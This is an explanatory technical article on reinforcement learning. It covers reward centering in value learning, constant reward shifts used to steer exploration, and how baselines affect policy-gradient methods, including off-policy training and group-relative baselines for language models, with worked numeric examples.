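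Subtracting the average reward was first used in algorithms without discounting. In 1993 Anton Schwartz proposed R-learning, which has no discount factor and learns differential values while estimating the average reward. It updates the average only after actions with the highest estimated value, so that exploratory actions don't distort the estimate. In 2021 Wan, Naik and Sutton showed that an agent can update the average after every action if it uses the TD error, and they proved that the lookup-table version, Differential Q-learning, converges. Q-learning with TD-based centering has the same update as Differential Q-learning when γ is 1. Naik and colleagues say their experience with these undiscounted algorithms led them to the idea of centering rewards in discounted ones.

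### How much centering helps

Naik and colleagues first tried TD-based centering with Q-learning on a queueing problem. Jobs worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points arrive one at a time, and the agent accepts or rejects each one depending on how many servers are free. Without centering, the highest action value in each state the agent met late in training averaged about 27 at a γ of 0.9, 268 at 0.99 and 1,434 at 0.999. With centering, the average never exceeded 0.51.

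The first two of those figures imply an average reward of about 2.7 per step, which would put the values near 2,700 at a γ of 0.999. After 80,000 steps, the uncentred learner's estimates had probably moved only about halfway to that level. Its performance also got worse as γ approached 1, while the centred learner's did not. When the experimenters added −8, −4, 4 or 8 to every reward, the uncentred learner's behaviour differed considerably between variants, while the centred learner's stayed much the same.

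They found similar patterns when an agent had to move a puck, balance a pendulum or catch falling fruit. In the fruit-catching task, plain Q-learning with a linear value estimate worked well with a high γ, but subtracting 2 from every reward was enough to disrupt it.

These are small problems. Wan and colleagues used fifteen continuing tasks with simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and six Atari games. They tested DDPG, TD3 and SAC, which learn off-policy from stored experience, as well as PPO, which learns on-policy, and DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. They measured the effect of each change as a percentage of the reward the agent had earned above what random actions earn, so a loss of more than 100% means that the agent did worse than random.

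Without centering, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 usually lowered performance. In Humanoid, where a two-legged robot has to run and starts again whenever it is about to fall, the performance of the four robot-control algorithms fell by 42% to 75%. Adding 100 to every reward did more harm. In the same task, PPO's performance fell by 46% and the other three algorithms did worse than the random policy.

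Centering brought the following gains on the fifteen robot tasks. The medians are calculated from the task-by-task results.

| Algorithm | Average gain | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 10% | 377% (Swimmer) |
| TD3 | 22% | 11% | 110% (Humanoid) |
| SAC | 158% | 3% | 2,273% (Swimmer) |
| PPO | 9% | 4% | 31% (HumanoidStandup) |

The averages overstate the gains from centering. Without Swimmer, the average gain for SAC would be about 7%. DQN gained 11% on average in the Atari games. Each figure also compares the best settings with centering against the best settings without it. In most of the robot tasks, the centred algorithms were tested with fifteen combinations of settings and the originals with two, which favours centering somewhat. Still, the gains are fairly consistent, and the largest loss in the robot tasks was 7%, for SAC in HumanoidStandup.

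The clearest benefit of centring rewards is that it protects against constant offsets. In the ten robot tasks with resets, adding 100 to every reward or subtracting 100 from it changed the centred algorithms' results by at most 8%.

Centering removes the offset that comes with a high discount factor (γ), but the agent still has to predict further into the future. In Humanoid with automatic resets, raising γ to 0.999 reduced DDPG's performance by 75% without centering and by under 3% with it. But in two tasks without resets, raising γ reduced performance by 51% for centered SAC and 66% for centered TD3. Wan and colleagues note that none of the algorithms had solved those tasks even at a γ of 0.99, and suggest that a longer horizon makes them harder still.

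When tested on all the algorithms, the simple running average also worked surprisingly well off-policy, although less well than the TD-based version. The stored experience comes from earlier versions of the agent's own policy, which may be close enough to the current one to keep the bias small.

Centering also reduces how much an agent must relearn when γ changes during training, for example from a short horizon to a longer one. In the three-state loop, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the ordinary value of A from 11 to 101, but its centred value only from 1.07 to 1.01. Naik and colleagues propose changing γ with centering as future work and have not tested it.

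### Learning the differences directly

If only differences between values matter, a network could learn those and leave out the level altogether. Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2026), in *Relative Value Learning*, train a network to estimate Δ(s, u), the value of state s minus the value of state u. Subtracting the Bellman equations of the two states gives the rule it has to satisfy:

$$\Delta(s,u) = r(s) - r(u) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[\Delta(s',u')]$$

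A constant added to every reward cancels in r(s) − r(u). In the three-state loop, applying the rule to A and B, then to B and C, then to C and A gives a difference of 2.01 between A and B at a γ of 0.99, and 100 never enters the calculation. Höftmann and colleagues prove that each use of the rule multiplies any error by at most γ, so repeated use converges to a single answer, the true differences.

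The network turns each of two states into a list of features, subtracts one list from the other and takes a weighted sum of the result. This is the same as computing an ordinary value for each state and subtracting, so the network can't represent anything new. Only the training changes, and it now corrects just the difference between the two values.

Part of the offset returns when the method supplies TD errors to PPO. PPO needs a value for each state, so the method sets the value of the first state in each stretch of experience to zero and measures the others relative to it. This adds (1 − γ) times the first state's original value to every TD error. In a continuing task with γ near 1, the added term is roughly the average reward, which is what reward centering subtracts. The term does not depend on the action, so it does not change the expected policy update, but it makes the updates noisier.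 Höftmann and colleagues reduce this noise by comparing the starting states of all the stretches in a batch and giving each one a suitable starting value.

PPO with the new method scored higher than standard PPO on 30 of 49 Atari games, with ten runs per game. Some differences were large in each direction, with the new method scoring about 139,000 against 37,000 for standard PPO in Video Pinball, but about 1,200 against 4,400 in Centipede. The new method is a workable alternative to ordinary value learning but not clearly better, and the tests covered only one algorithm and one family of games.

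Centering is more complicated with a neural network because there are two versions of the TD error, and they can differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) calls them explicit and implicit. The explicit TD error is the usual target minus prediction. The implicit TD error is the change in the prediction after the update, divided by the learning rate. In a lookup table the two are equal. In a linear model updated on one example at a time, the implicit error is the explicit error times the squared length of the feature vector, so if that squared length is 4, the prediction moves four times as far as it would in a lookup table. In deep networks the two errors can differ even more.

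This matters because the convergence proof for TD-based centering uses the link between $\bar R$ and the sum of the values, which holds only if the average tracks the actual changes in the predictions. In the Atari game Breakout, Rojas and Lee ran a deep version of Differential Q-learning from three different initial guesses for the average reward. The estimate could diverge with the explicit error and was much more stable with the implicit error.

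They tested reward centering itself only in Pong, where the explicit version was stable and the implicit version scored higher. Wan and colleagues used explicit errors throughout and still saw gains across many tasks, so the instability is probably not a general obstacle to centering. The instability may explain why the second learning rate sometimes needs careful tuning.

### When nothing resets the environment

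Removing the offset does not help an agent that never finds the better actions. Most deep reinforcement learning experiments make those actions easier to find by returning the agent to a starting position from time to time. To measure how much these resets help, Wan and colleagues added random resets to five robot tasks that had none, with a probability of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 at each step.

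In Swimmer, where a jointed robot wriggles through water, the reward with the best of the three rates rose by 1,384% for SAC, 465% for TD3 and 370% for DDPG, but only 9% for PPO. In HumanoidStandup, where a robot lying on the ground has to get up, the gains ranged from 13% to 201%. Resets made little difference in two robot-arm tasks.

The recordings suggest two causes. In HumanoidStandup without resets, DDPG spent long periods in a few low-scoring positions that it could physically have left. A reset would have moved it elsewhere. In Swimmer, the robot's recorded angle had no limits, and during one run of TD3 it drifted from 0 to about −50 radians, or eight full turns, within a million steps. The network therefore kept receiving new values for postures the robot had already been in. With the angle wrapped to a single turn, DDPG's reward rose by 1,608%, SAC's by 1,027% and TD3's by 347%.

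Letting the agent decide when to reset improved PPO's results in two tasks compared with automatic resets. In Humanoid, all four algorithms did considerably worse this way, and DDPG ended up earning less than random actions do with automatic resets.

The penalty for a reset also affected how well the agents learned. In Humanoid, raising it from 1 to 100 reduced TD3's resets from about 275 to 6 in every 10,000 steps and increased its reward before penalties from 6.2 to 7.8 per step. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the same change lowered TD3's reward from 6.9 to 4.3. Wan and colleagues conclude that designers should tune the penalty like a setting of the algorithm, even though it is formally part of the task.

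### Shifting rewards to steer exploration

A constant offset can also be useful because it affects which actions an agent tries. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a left lever, which gives a reward of 1, and a right lever, which gives a reward of 2. The agent considers only the next reward and always pulls the lever with the higher estimate. Both estimates start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the agent pulls the left lever first, that lever's estimate rises to 0.1, and the agent never tries the right one.

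If we subtract 3 from both rewards, the left lever gives −2 and the right lever gives −1. After the first pull, the left lever's estimate is −0.2. The untried right lever still has an estimate of 0, so the agent pulls it next. It switches between the two for a while and settles on the right lever once the left lever's estimate falls below −1.

In a continuing task with discounting, adding b to every reward shifts all the true values by b/(1 − γ), while the initial estimates stay near zero. A negative b therefore makes the initial estimates too high (optimistic). Each action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so the agent favours actions it has not tried. A positive b makes the initial estimates too low, so the agent tends to repeat actions it has already tried. The shift formally changes the objective but not the best policy, and it affects behaviour only through the gap between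 the initial estimates and the true values.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends to deep networks Wiewiora's result that shaping is equivalent to changing the initial action values. Adding b to every reward during training and then subtracting b/(1 − γ) from the estimates amounts to training on the original rewards from initial estimates near −b/(1 − γ). At a γ of 0.99, a shift of −0.5 is like starting every estimate 50 points higher. The match is looser in a network than in a lookup table, because an update for one action also changes the estimates for actions the agent has not tried.

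They tested the idea in three settings, with ten runs per method. The first was offline learning, where the agent has a fixed log of past actions and cannot try anything new. Overestimating an action is dangerous here because the agent cannot find out that the estimate is wrong. As expected, positive shifts improved both offline algorithms, BCQ and CQL, and negative shifts made them worse.

For robot control, they trained three value networks on the same experience, with rewards shifted by −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and picked one network at random for each policy update. This beat standard TD3 in all five tasks. In most of them it also beat a version with three unshifted networks, which suggests the shifts helped, not just the extra networks.

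The third setting was exploration with rare rewards, in a car-on-a-hill task and four small mazes. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved DQN. Sun and colleagues also combined DQN with random network distillation, a method that gives the agent an extra reward for unfamiliar situations. Without a shift, the extra reward made DQN worse. They explain that the extra reward starts out positive almost everywhere, so at first it acts like a positive shift and discourages the agent from trying new actions. When they subtracted a constant to make the extra reward negative, the combination did better than plain DQN.

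The agent also has to reach a new situation before an extra reward for novelty can encourage it to go there, whereas an optimistic estimate makes an action attractive before the agent has tried it.

The mazes end when the agent succeeds, so a deduction at every step also rewards finishing sooner, which may explain some of the improvement. Naik and colleagues accept that such shifts helped in some episodic problems but do not expect them to help in general.

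The size of the shift also matters. Wan and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward in their robot tasks, which at a γ of 0.99 lowers all values by 10,000. In the ten tasks with resets, all four uncentred algorithms got worse every time, by between 9% and 283%, so negative shifts don't always help. A 1% error in a value near −10,000 is 100 points, far more than the difference one action usually makes in these tasks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for choosing the constant.

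### Can an agent have both?

Centering removes the constant offset that reward shifting relies on. If a designer subtracts 0.5 from every reward, a learner that centers its rewards gradually lowers its estimate of the average by 0.5, and the centered rewards return to their earlier values. Any extra exploration lasts only until the estimate has adjusted.

A centred learner avoids the pessimism of the two-lever example, though. Naik and colleagues prove that a policy's exact centred values average zero across the states it visits, weighted by how often it visits each one. An untried action with an estimate of zero therefore looks about average. The agent tends to try it when its known options are worse than usual, and to ignore it when they are better.

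Starting with high value estimates instead of shifting the rewards would restore little optimism under TD-based centering. The high estimates would produce negative TD errors everywhere, which would lower $\bar R$ until the errors averaged out, and most of the optimism would be gone before the agent had tried many new actions. A simple running average depends only on the rewards, so with it the high estimates would fall only where the agent had been.

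Centering and shifting rarely compete in practice. Centering is meant for continuing tasks with frequent rewards, where the offset mainly hinders learning. Shifting worked best with rare rewards or a fixed log of data, where how the agent values untried actions matters most. In a continuing task that needs both, the incentive to explore has to differ between actions or states, because centering removes anything that is the same everywhere. Random actions would also work, and Naik and colleagues had their Q-learning agents take one 10% of the time. An extra reward for novelty should also survive centering, since subtracting the average would remove the part that is uniform early on and leave the differences between familiar and unfamiliar situations. That might remove the need for the constant that Sun and colleagues had to subtract by hand, but they did not test the combination.

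## What does subtracting a baseline do when a policy is trained directly?

Adding a constant to every reward makes each REINFORCE update larger and noisier. It can't slow REINFORCE in the way it slows a value learner, because REINFORCE keeps no value estimates. Subtracting a baseline removes the constant. As long as the agent learns from its own current behaviour, this doesn't change the average update, though it can still affect which action the policy settles on. When the agent learns from older data, the baseline also changes the average update.

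### Where the update comes from

Take a single decision. The policy chooses action a with probability π(a), and the action earns r(a), so the expected reward J is the sum of π(a) r(a) over all actions. To improve the policy, the agent needs the gradient of J, which is the direction in which changing the parameters θ raises J fastest. It can't add up the terms directly, because it doesn't know the rewards of actions it has not tried. But the gradient of π(a) equals π(a) times the gradient of log π(a), so

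$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a r(a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a)\,]$$

The last expression is an average over actions sampled from the policy. The agent can therefore take one action, multiply its reward by ∇ log π(a), and get an estimate of the gradient that is correct on average.

The same steps work for an episode. An episode's probability is the product of the probabilities of the policy's actions and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms have zero gradient because they don't depend on θ. This leaves the return times the sum of ∇ log π over the actions taken. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) classifies REINFORCE as a Monte Carlo method because it learns from the returns of complete sampled episodes.

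Now subtract a number b from the reward. The average update changes by b times the average of ∇ log π(a), which is

$$b \sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a)}{\pi(a)} = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever θ is, so their sum has zero gradient. We can move b outside the sum only because it is the same for every action. It may differ between states in an episode, since the state is already fixed when the agent acts. For the same reason, rewards that arrived before an action add nothing to the expected gradient, so REINFORCE multiplies each action's term by the return from that action onward.

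The baseline b is usually the value of the state, V(s), and subtracting it leaves the advantage. This subtraction works only inside the update rule. If a designer subtracted V(s) in the objective instead, every policy would score zero, because the objective would be the policy's expected return minus itself.

### The variance of a two-action example

Suppose action A gives a reward of 10 and action B gives a reward of 11. The policy has one parameter θ and chooses B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then ∇ log π is 1 − p for B and −p for A. The table gives the change in θ after one action, before multiplying by the learning rate.

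| Probability of B | Baseline | Update after A | Update after B | Average update | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | −5 | 5.5 | 0.25 | 27.56 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 (the value) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None | −9 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 9.18 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 (the value) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 10.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

In the first row, the standard deviation is 5.25 and the average is 0.25, so the agent would need to average 441 updates to reduce the standard error to the size of the average. With a baseline of 10.5, one update is enough.

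When p is 0.9, the value of the state is no longer the baseline with the least variance. The general formula, which Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, take from earlier work, is

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(a)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a)\rVert^2\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a)\rVert^2\,]}$$

It is an average reward in which actions that move the parameters further count for more. Those tend to be the rare ones. In the example the formula gives 11 − p, while the value is 10 + p, so the two agree only when p is 0.5. The variance is p(1 − p)(b − b*)², so it grows with the square of the distance from b* in either direction. (It can reach zero here only because there are two actions with fixed rewards. With more actions or with random rewards, some noise usually remains.)

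Using the value as the baseline can even be worse than using no baseline. *ABC* (2026), a paper on reducing variance in reinforcement learning, gives an example with rewards of 0 and 1. Once the probability p of the better action exceeds 2/3, subtracting the exact value increases the variance. When p is 0.9, the variance is 0.0576 with the value baseline and 0.0009 without it. The best baseline is then 1 − p, or 0.1, and using no baseline is the same as using 0, which is much closer to 0.1 than the value of 0.9 is.

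### Same variance, different behaviour

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard view that a baseline changes only the variance of the gradient estimate. That is a fair summary of its effect on the expected gradient, but an agent makes a series of updates, and each one affects which action it tries next.

In the earlier example with rewards of 10 and 11 and p at 0.5, baselines of 0 and 21 give the same variance of 27.56 because they are equally far from 10.5. With a baseline of 0, choosing A moves θ by −5 and choosing B moves it by 5.5, so whichever action the agent takes becomes more likely. With a baseline of 21, choosing A moves θ by 5.5 and choosing B moves it by −5, so whichever action the agent takes becomes less likely. On average, both baselines favour B by the same amount. But after a few unlucky choices of A at the start, an agent with the low baseline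 may hardly ever try B again, whereas one with the high baseline is pushed back towards B.

Chung and colleagues call the low-baseline behaviour *committal* and the high-baseline behaviour *non-committal*. The effect is in the same direction as with value learners, where subtracting a constant from every reward made untried actions look better. But a policy trained directly has no initial value estimates that could be optimistic, and the effect comes from the sign of each update.

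They tested this on a three-armed bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of three arms and nothing else changes. The arms paid 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy started badly, with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88% respectively. It learned by *natural policy gradient*, a variant of REINFORCE that rescales each step to allow for how strongly the parameters affect the policy. In this setting every arm has a score, its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score, and pulling arm a changes its score by

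$$\alpha\,\frac{r(a)-b}{\pi(a)}$$

where α is the step size. Dividing by π(a) means that a pull of a rare arm causes a big change.

Each baseline was tested in fifteen runs. With the minimum-variance baseline, and with one 0.5 lower, some runs ended on the arm that pays 0.7. With a baseline 0.5 higher than the minimum-variance one, every run reached the best arm, even though the updates were exactly as noisy as with the lower one. Every run also reached the best arm with the value as the baseline, although some were slow.

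The minimum-variance baseline fails because it can fall below 0.7, the middle arm's reward. Rarely pulled arms cause the biggest updates, so this baseline gives their rewards the most weight. Once the worst arm has become the rarest, its reward of 0 lowers the baseline, and from then on every pull of the middle arm makes the next one more likely. With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, pulling the best arm would raise its probability and pulling either of the others would lower theirs, so every pull would favour the best arm. Chung and colleagues prove that such a baseline leads to the best arm with probability 1, while the minimum-variance baseline can fail. However, choosing such a baseline requires already knowing a good deal about the arms' rewards.

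A simpler case shows how an agent can get permanently stuck on the worse of two arms. Suppose the arms give rewards of 1 and 0, and the fixed baseline is −1. Subtracting the baseline turns even the reward of 0 into 1. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the share of runs that ended on the worse arm rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased. With any fixed baseline between 0 and 1, every update would have moved the policy towards the better arm.

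Some of those runs would not recover even with longer training. Suppose the chance of trying the other arm is 10% on the next pull, then 1%, then 0.1%, and so on for as long as the agent keeps choosing the wrong arm. The chance that it never switches is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × …, or about 89%. If the chance of switching falls more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance that the agent has not switched after n pulls is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero. An agent can therefore keep growing more confident in a bad arm and still switch, provided its confidence grows slowly enough.

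The pattern also appeared in a larger task, a ten-by-ten grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. The best goal was in the furthest room, so the agent had to cross a room with a worse goal to reach it. Chung and colleagues gave the learner exact action values and averaged 50 runs per baseline. Policies with lower baselines became deterministic sooner and tended to earn less. When the baseline was 1 less than the minimum-variance baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines earned more, but they kept exploring and did not fully settle on the best route.

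### Why the value is a good baseline

The value baseline reached the best arm in the bandit although it doesn't minimise variance. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) proves that natural policy gradient reaches the best arm with probability 1 when the baseline is the true value and the step size is suitable. The expected shortfall in reward then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Without a baseline, the same method has a positive probability of settling on a worse arm when all rewards are positive.

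This happens because the value changes with the policy, so each further pull of an arm adds less as the policy gets closer to committing to it. Suppose the policy in the three-armed bandit pulls the middle arm 99% of the time, the best arm 0.1% and the worst arm 0.9%. The value is then 0.694. Another pull of the middle arm has an advantage of only 0.006, compared with a reward of 0.7 without a baseline, so the step towards that arm is over a hundred times smaller. If the policy pulls the middle arm 99.9% of the time, with the other two arms in the same ratio, the advantage falls to 0.0006.

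With a constant step size and no baseline, repeated pulls of one arm raise its score at a steady rate, and the probability of trying any other arm falls exponentially. With the value baseline, the score grows only logarithmically with the number of pulls, and the probability of trying another arm falls no faster than 1/t. The product above shows that this is slow enough for the agent to eventually try every arm again. When it pulls the best arm more often, the value rises above 0.7 and the middle arm starts to lose probability.

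The value baseline helps without bounding the variance of the updates. In the same example, a pull of the best arm changes its score by (1 − 0.694)/0.001 = 306 times the step size. With the step size of 0.025 that Chung and colleagues used, one pull would raise the best arm's probability from 0.1% to about 68%. The change in score grows as the best arm becomes less likely, so the variance has no upper limit. Mei and colleagues conclude that the value baseline helps by limiting the updates that would make the policy commit to an arm, and that reduced noise can't explain the benefit.

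A policy can take a very long time to leave a worse arm for the best one. In one simulation with 20 arms, the best arm had an average reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95, and each reward was extremely noisy. The policy started with 88% of its probability on the second-best arm and took about eight million steps to leave it.

### How far these results go

The proofs cover bandits and natural policy gradient, and one extends to small tasks with several states. That result, from Mei and colleagues, requires exact action values and a nonzero chance of starting in every state. When a bandit's rewards are noisy, the step size also depends on how far the sampled arm's true average is from the policy's value, which an agent wouldn't know. Mei and colleagues leave open what happens when the baseline is an estimate, as it nearly always is.

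Ordinary policy gradient is less prone to permanent failure because its steps shrink when the policy is nearly deterministic. Chung and colleagues prove that it finds the better arm of a two-armed bandit in the long run, although in practice a negative baseline could still leave it near the wrong arm for a long time. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) studies an update that always finds the best of several arms with fixed rewards, with or without the value baseline. With the baseline, every pull after a certain point raises the best arm's probability. If the baseline is removed and at least one other arm pays a positive reward, some pulls keep lowering that probability no matter how long training continues.

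If the main benefit of a baseline is to restrain updates, other ways of restraining them should make the baseline less important. *Zero Collapse* (2026) provides some evidence for this from a task in which the reward drops to zero once the action crosses a threshold. At a small learning rate, REINFORCE repeatedly crossed the threshold without a baseline and did so much less often with one. At a learning rate ten times higher, some runs failed even with a baseline. In one comparison using an optimiser that adapts its own step size, REINFORCE kept a high reward with or without a baseline, in all three runs at every setting tested.

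A more direct remedy is to stop the policy from choosing all of its own training data. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient finds the best arm with any bounded baseline if a separate policy gathers the data and tries every arm often enough. The update must then reweight each sample, as TD-based reward centering does, which is called *importance sampling*. Without this reweighting, off-policy data makes the baseline matter much more.

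### When the data come from another policy

The proof that a baseline drops out of the average update assumed that actions are sampled from π, the same policy that appears inside the logarithm. If an older policy μ gathered the data, the average of ∇ log π(a) is no longer zero, and following it makes π more like μ. Subtracting a baseline b therefore adds a push away from μ, scaled by b.

In the two-action example, suppose the current policy chooses each action half the time, but the data come from a policy that chose B only 20% of the time. Without a baseline, the average update is

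$$0.2 \times 11 \times 0.5 \;-\; 0.8 \times 10 \times 0.5 = -2.9$$

so the policy moves towards the worse action, simply because the data contain more of it. A baseline of 10.2, the average reward in the data, changes the update to +0.16. A baseline of 12 changes it to +0.7.

Importance sampling fixes this by multiplying each sample by π(a)/μ(a), which restores the original average. But for long sequences, the correction is a product with one factor per step. If each of 100 words in an answer is 1.1 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, the answer's weight is nearly 14,000. A few such answers can outweigh the rest of the batch, so people who train language models on older answers often look for ways to avoid the full correction.

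Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, leave out the correction and ask what the baseline V does on its own. For a policy with a separate score for each answer, they work out where training ends if the data policy μ stays fixed. When V is below the average reward in the data, written $V^\mu$, the final policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(\mu(y)\,(r(y)-V)-\tau,\;0\big)}{V^\mu - V}$$

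where the constant τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer keeps some probability if it was common enough in the data and scored far enough above the baseline.

Consider again the arms that pay 1, 0.7 and 0, and suppose the data policy pulled them 10%, 60% and 30% of the time. The average reward in the data is 0.52.

| Baseline | Final share of the best arm | Middle arm | Worst arm | Average reward |
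|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 13% | 67% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 0 | 19% | 81% | 0% | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 89% | 0% | 0.73 |
| 0.52 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 |

With the baseline at the average reward of 0.52, the policy keeps only the arm with the largest μ(y)(r(y) − V). This is the middle arm, because it was six times as common in the data as the best one. If the agent then gathers data with this policy, the best arm never appears. With a baseline of 0, the policy keeps the best arm. Its share relative to the middle arm grows by a factor of 1/0.7 in every round of gathering and training, and it overtakes the middle arm in the sixth round.

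A baseline below the average reward can still be too high. In this example, any baseline of 0.4 or more eliminates the best arm in the first round. Arnal and colleagues prove that repeated rounds lead to the best reward only if the baseline is below a threshold that depends on the starting data. A very low baseline is safe, but learning is slow because the policy mostly copies the data.

A test of the theory used a bandit with 100 arms and an average reward in the data of about 0.54. The final policy kept many arms when the baseline was below that average, but only one when the baseline reached or exceeded it, and 40 further rounds of training did not help. Baselines just below the average (0.525 and 0.54) also led to lower final rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less.

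The same switch appeared when they trained Llama 8B, a language model, on high-school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The model generated eight answers to each problem, and the baseline was their mean reward plus an offset. The copy of the model that generated the answers was updated only every 250 steps, so most of the training data came from an out-of-date policy. With an offset of 0, all seven runs collapsed late in training. Positive offsets caused earlier collapse, while an offset of −0.1 made training more stable. Among negative offsets, accuracy tended to improve as the offset approached zero, so the best setting was close to the value at which training collapsed. Qwen 3B, a smaller model, showed the same pattern.

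Lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the weight of every answer in the data, good or bad. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out that the resulting loss is the ordinary REINFORCE loss plus a term that trains the model to imitate the earlier version of itself that generated the data. The baseline still appears in the update rule, and the policy isn't rewarded for changing it, but with off-policy data it is also part of the training objective.

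### Tapering the wrong answers

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) reach the same view of the baseline by a different argument in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. They show that a baseline of c adds a term to the loss equal to −c times the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from the data policy to the current one, so a negative c pulls the model towards the data policy and a positive c pushes it away.

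The danger comes from answers that score below the baseline. In off-policy training, these answers stay in the data and every pass lowers their probability further, whereas in on-policy training they disappear from the data because the model soon stops producing them. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the off-policy loss can keep falling this way forever. Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on grade-school mathematics problems with rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's solutions did not state an answer in the required form.

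They say the baseline must be at or below the lowest reward, here −1, to rule this out in general. No answer is then pushed down, but the model also learns nothing from its mistakes. Arnal and colleagues require only that the baseline be below the average reward, which guarantees that their final policy earns at least as much as the data policy. The two results are compatible. When every answer has its own score, a bad answer's score can fall forever while its probability settles harmlessly at zero. But in a language model all answers share the same parameters, so pushing down a bad answer can damage good ones too.

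The average reward also differs between problems. About a third of the answers in Le Roux and colleagues' standard training data were wrong, so the overall average reward was about 0.33, above the effective baseline of 0. But on any problem where the model was wrong more than half the time, the average was below 0, so the baseline was too high. This may partly explain why training collapsed, and it is a reason to set a separate baseline for each problem, as Arnal and colleagues did.

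The paper's *tapered* method keeps the full weight on right answers and gives each wrong answer the weight π/μ, capped at 1. If the older model gave a wrong answer a probability of 10% and the current one gives it 1%, its weight is 0.1. The push away from a wrong answer therefore weakens as the model becomes less likely to produce it. With this change, training stayed stable and did better than training on right answers alone.

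Once wrong answers are safe to use, a different baseline works best. With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline of c gives each right answer a weight of 1 − c and each wrong one a weight of 1 + c, before any tapering. If a fraction p of the answers is right, their share of the total weight is

$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c) + (1-p)\,(1+c)}$$

Setting the baseline c to the average reward always gives right answers 50% of the weight. Le Roux and colleagues varied c on two sets of 50,000 answers, one with 10% right answers and one with 50%. Accuracy was highest when right answers had around 10% to 20% of the weight, and fell markedly when they had more than half. In the set with 50% right answers, the 10% to 20% range corresponds to a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8, well above the average reward of 0.

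Arnal and colleagues recommend a baseline slightly below the average, while the best results in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* came from one well above it. Tapering probably explains the difference, because it removes the main danger of a high baseline. Both sets of experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other tasks.

### Making the average reward a safe baseline

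Many methods for language models add a penalty, scaled by a factor β, for moving away from a fixed *reference policy*, usually the model before training. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that this penalty can also make the average the right baseline, even with off-policy data.

Suppose action A earns 10 and action B earns 11, the reference policy chooses each half the time, and β is 1. The best policy under the penalty chooses B about 73% of the time. The reward after the penalty is then 11 − ln(0.73/0.5) = 10.62 for B and 10 − ln(0.27/0.5) = 10.62 for A. Subtracting the average leaves zero for both actions, so the update is zero however often each action appears in the data. Without the penalty, the best policy would always choose B, and samples of A would keep producing updates.

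Cao and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of updates that score whole answers, only those that use either full importance sampling or this combination of penalty and baseline leave the best policy unchanged. This property does not guarantee that training reaches the best policy. Their guarantee for the average-reward baseline requires data that cover every policy the model might adopt. Lowering the baseline by a constant makes the policy more conservative on answers that are rare in the data, so the data need to cover only one good policy. The model is then guaranteed to do about as well as that policy.

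## What happens when a language model's answers are graded against one another?

The average score of a language model's answers to the same prompt is an easily computed estimate of the prompt's value. Most reinforcement learning for language models now uses this average as the baseline instead of learning values with a second network. Subtracting the average does not change the objective if each score depends only on the answer itself, but it does if answers affect one another's scores. Dividing by the spread of the scores also changes the objective.

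### From a critic to a group of answers

PPO, long the standard method for training language models on human feedback, also trains a value network called a *critic*. It can require up to four models in memory at once: the model in training, a frozen reference copy, the critic, and a reward model that scores the answers (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, *Back to Basics*, 2024). According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the critic is typically about as large as the model in training. It is also hard to train, because the score usually comes only at the last token (a word or part of a word), while the critic has to predict it at every earlier token.

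A critic makes updates less noisy, but Ahmadian and colleagues doubted that a pretrained model needs much noise reduction. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, while an untrained agent acts almost at random. The researchers varied the PPO setting that controls how much the advantage relies on the critic's predictions instead of the final score. The reward was highest when the critic served only as a baseline, and it fell steadily as the advantage relied more on the critic's predictions.

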